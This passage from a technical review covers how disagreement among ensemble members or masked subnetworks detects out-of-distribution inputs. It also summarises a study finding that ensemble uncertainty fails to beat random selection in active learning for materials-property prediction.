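*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* also describes a way to recover the hidden disagreement. Kirsch took one wide MNIST network and learned ten masks, each of which switches off some of the weights. The training favoured masks that differed from each other but still gave accurate predictions. The ten masked networks disagreed nearly as much as the members of a real ensemble, but the entropy of their average prediction detected Fashion-MNIST less well than the original network's entropy. Kirsch considers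 the results consistent with internal averaging but doesn't treat them as proof of it.

### Better features or more disagreement?

For detectors that use a single network, improving the network can matter more than adding variety. In its image experiments, *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* used the first five CIFAR-10 classes as familiar data, the other five as similar but unfamiliar images, and SVHN as very different ones. As in the newsgroup experiment, 32 output layers shared one frozen network, and their disagreement was the detection score.

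| Frozen network and output layers | AUROC, other CIFAR-10 classes | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (82.1% accurate), ordinary | 0.646 | 0.697 |
| Wide ResNet (93.5% accurate), ordinary | 0.746 | 0.845 |
| Wide ResNet, perpendicular weights | 0.771 | 0.869 |

Replacing the small network with the Wide ResNet raised AUROC by 0.10 and 0.15, while forcing the output layers to have perpendicular weights added only 0.025 and 0.024. The Wide ResNet improved a detector that uses no class labels even more, raising its AUROC from 0.223 to 0.792. On the small network, that detector had scored SVHN as more familiar than CIFAR-10.

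The paper mainly proposes decorrelating the members' activations instead of their weights. On a larger Wide ResNet, this raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.922 with perpendicular weights to 0.946, but made almost no difference for the other CIFAR-10 classes (0.881 against 0.878). This is a small success for deliberate diversity, although the baseline is a set of output layers on one network rather than independent seeds.

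Separate networks were still clearly better calibrated. On the small network, decorrelation lowered ECE from 0.135 to 0.090, while a deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.035. The deep ensemble's predictions also varied more than twice as much between members, but it needed a full network for each member.

### Using disagreement to choose new data

If disagreement between models shows where predictions are unreliable, it should help researchers decide which data to collect next. Active learning uses this idea by repeatedly adding the examples with the most uncertain predictions to the training set. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on predicting the properties of materials.

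They left all compounds containing fluorine out of the training data and used them as the unfamiliar set. In a second version, they left out iron compounds instead. The fluorine test was much harder. For formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, a single network's average error rose from 0.036 to 1.091 electronvolts per atom on fluorine compounds, but only from 0.037 to 0.064 on iron compounds.

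Dale and colleagues compared an ensemble of five networks trained from different random seeds with 500 networks sampled around one trained solution. Before any recalibration, the sampled networks' uncertainties were better calibrated for the formation energy of fluorine compounds, while the ensemble's were better calibrated for band gap, an electronic property. The sampled networks' advantage on formation energy came partly from a loose sampling rule that allowed networks with a training loss about 30 times the original network's, which made their predictions less accurate and their error bars wider.

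The seeds were slightly more efficient than the sampled networks for choosing new data, but neither method reliably beat picking compounds at random. With fluorine, the sampled networks didn't outperform random choice until about half of the available compounds were in the training set. Recalibrating the uncertainties on familiar compounds generally didn't help. Random forests and boosted decision trees also failed to beat random choice on formation energy, so the difficulty isn't specific to neural networks or to the number of modes they cover.
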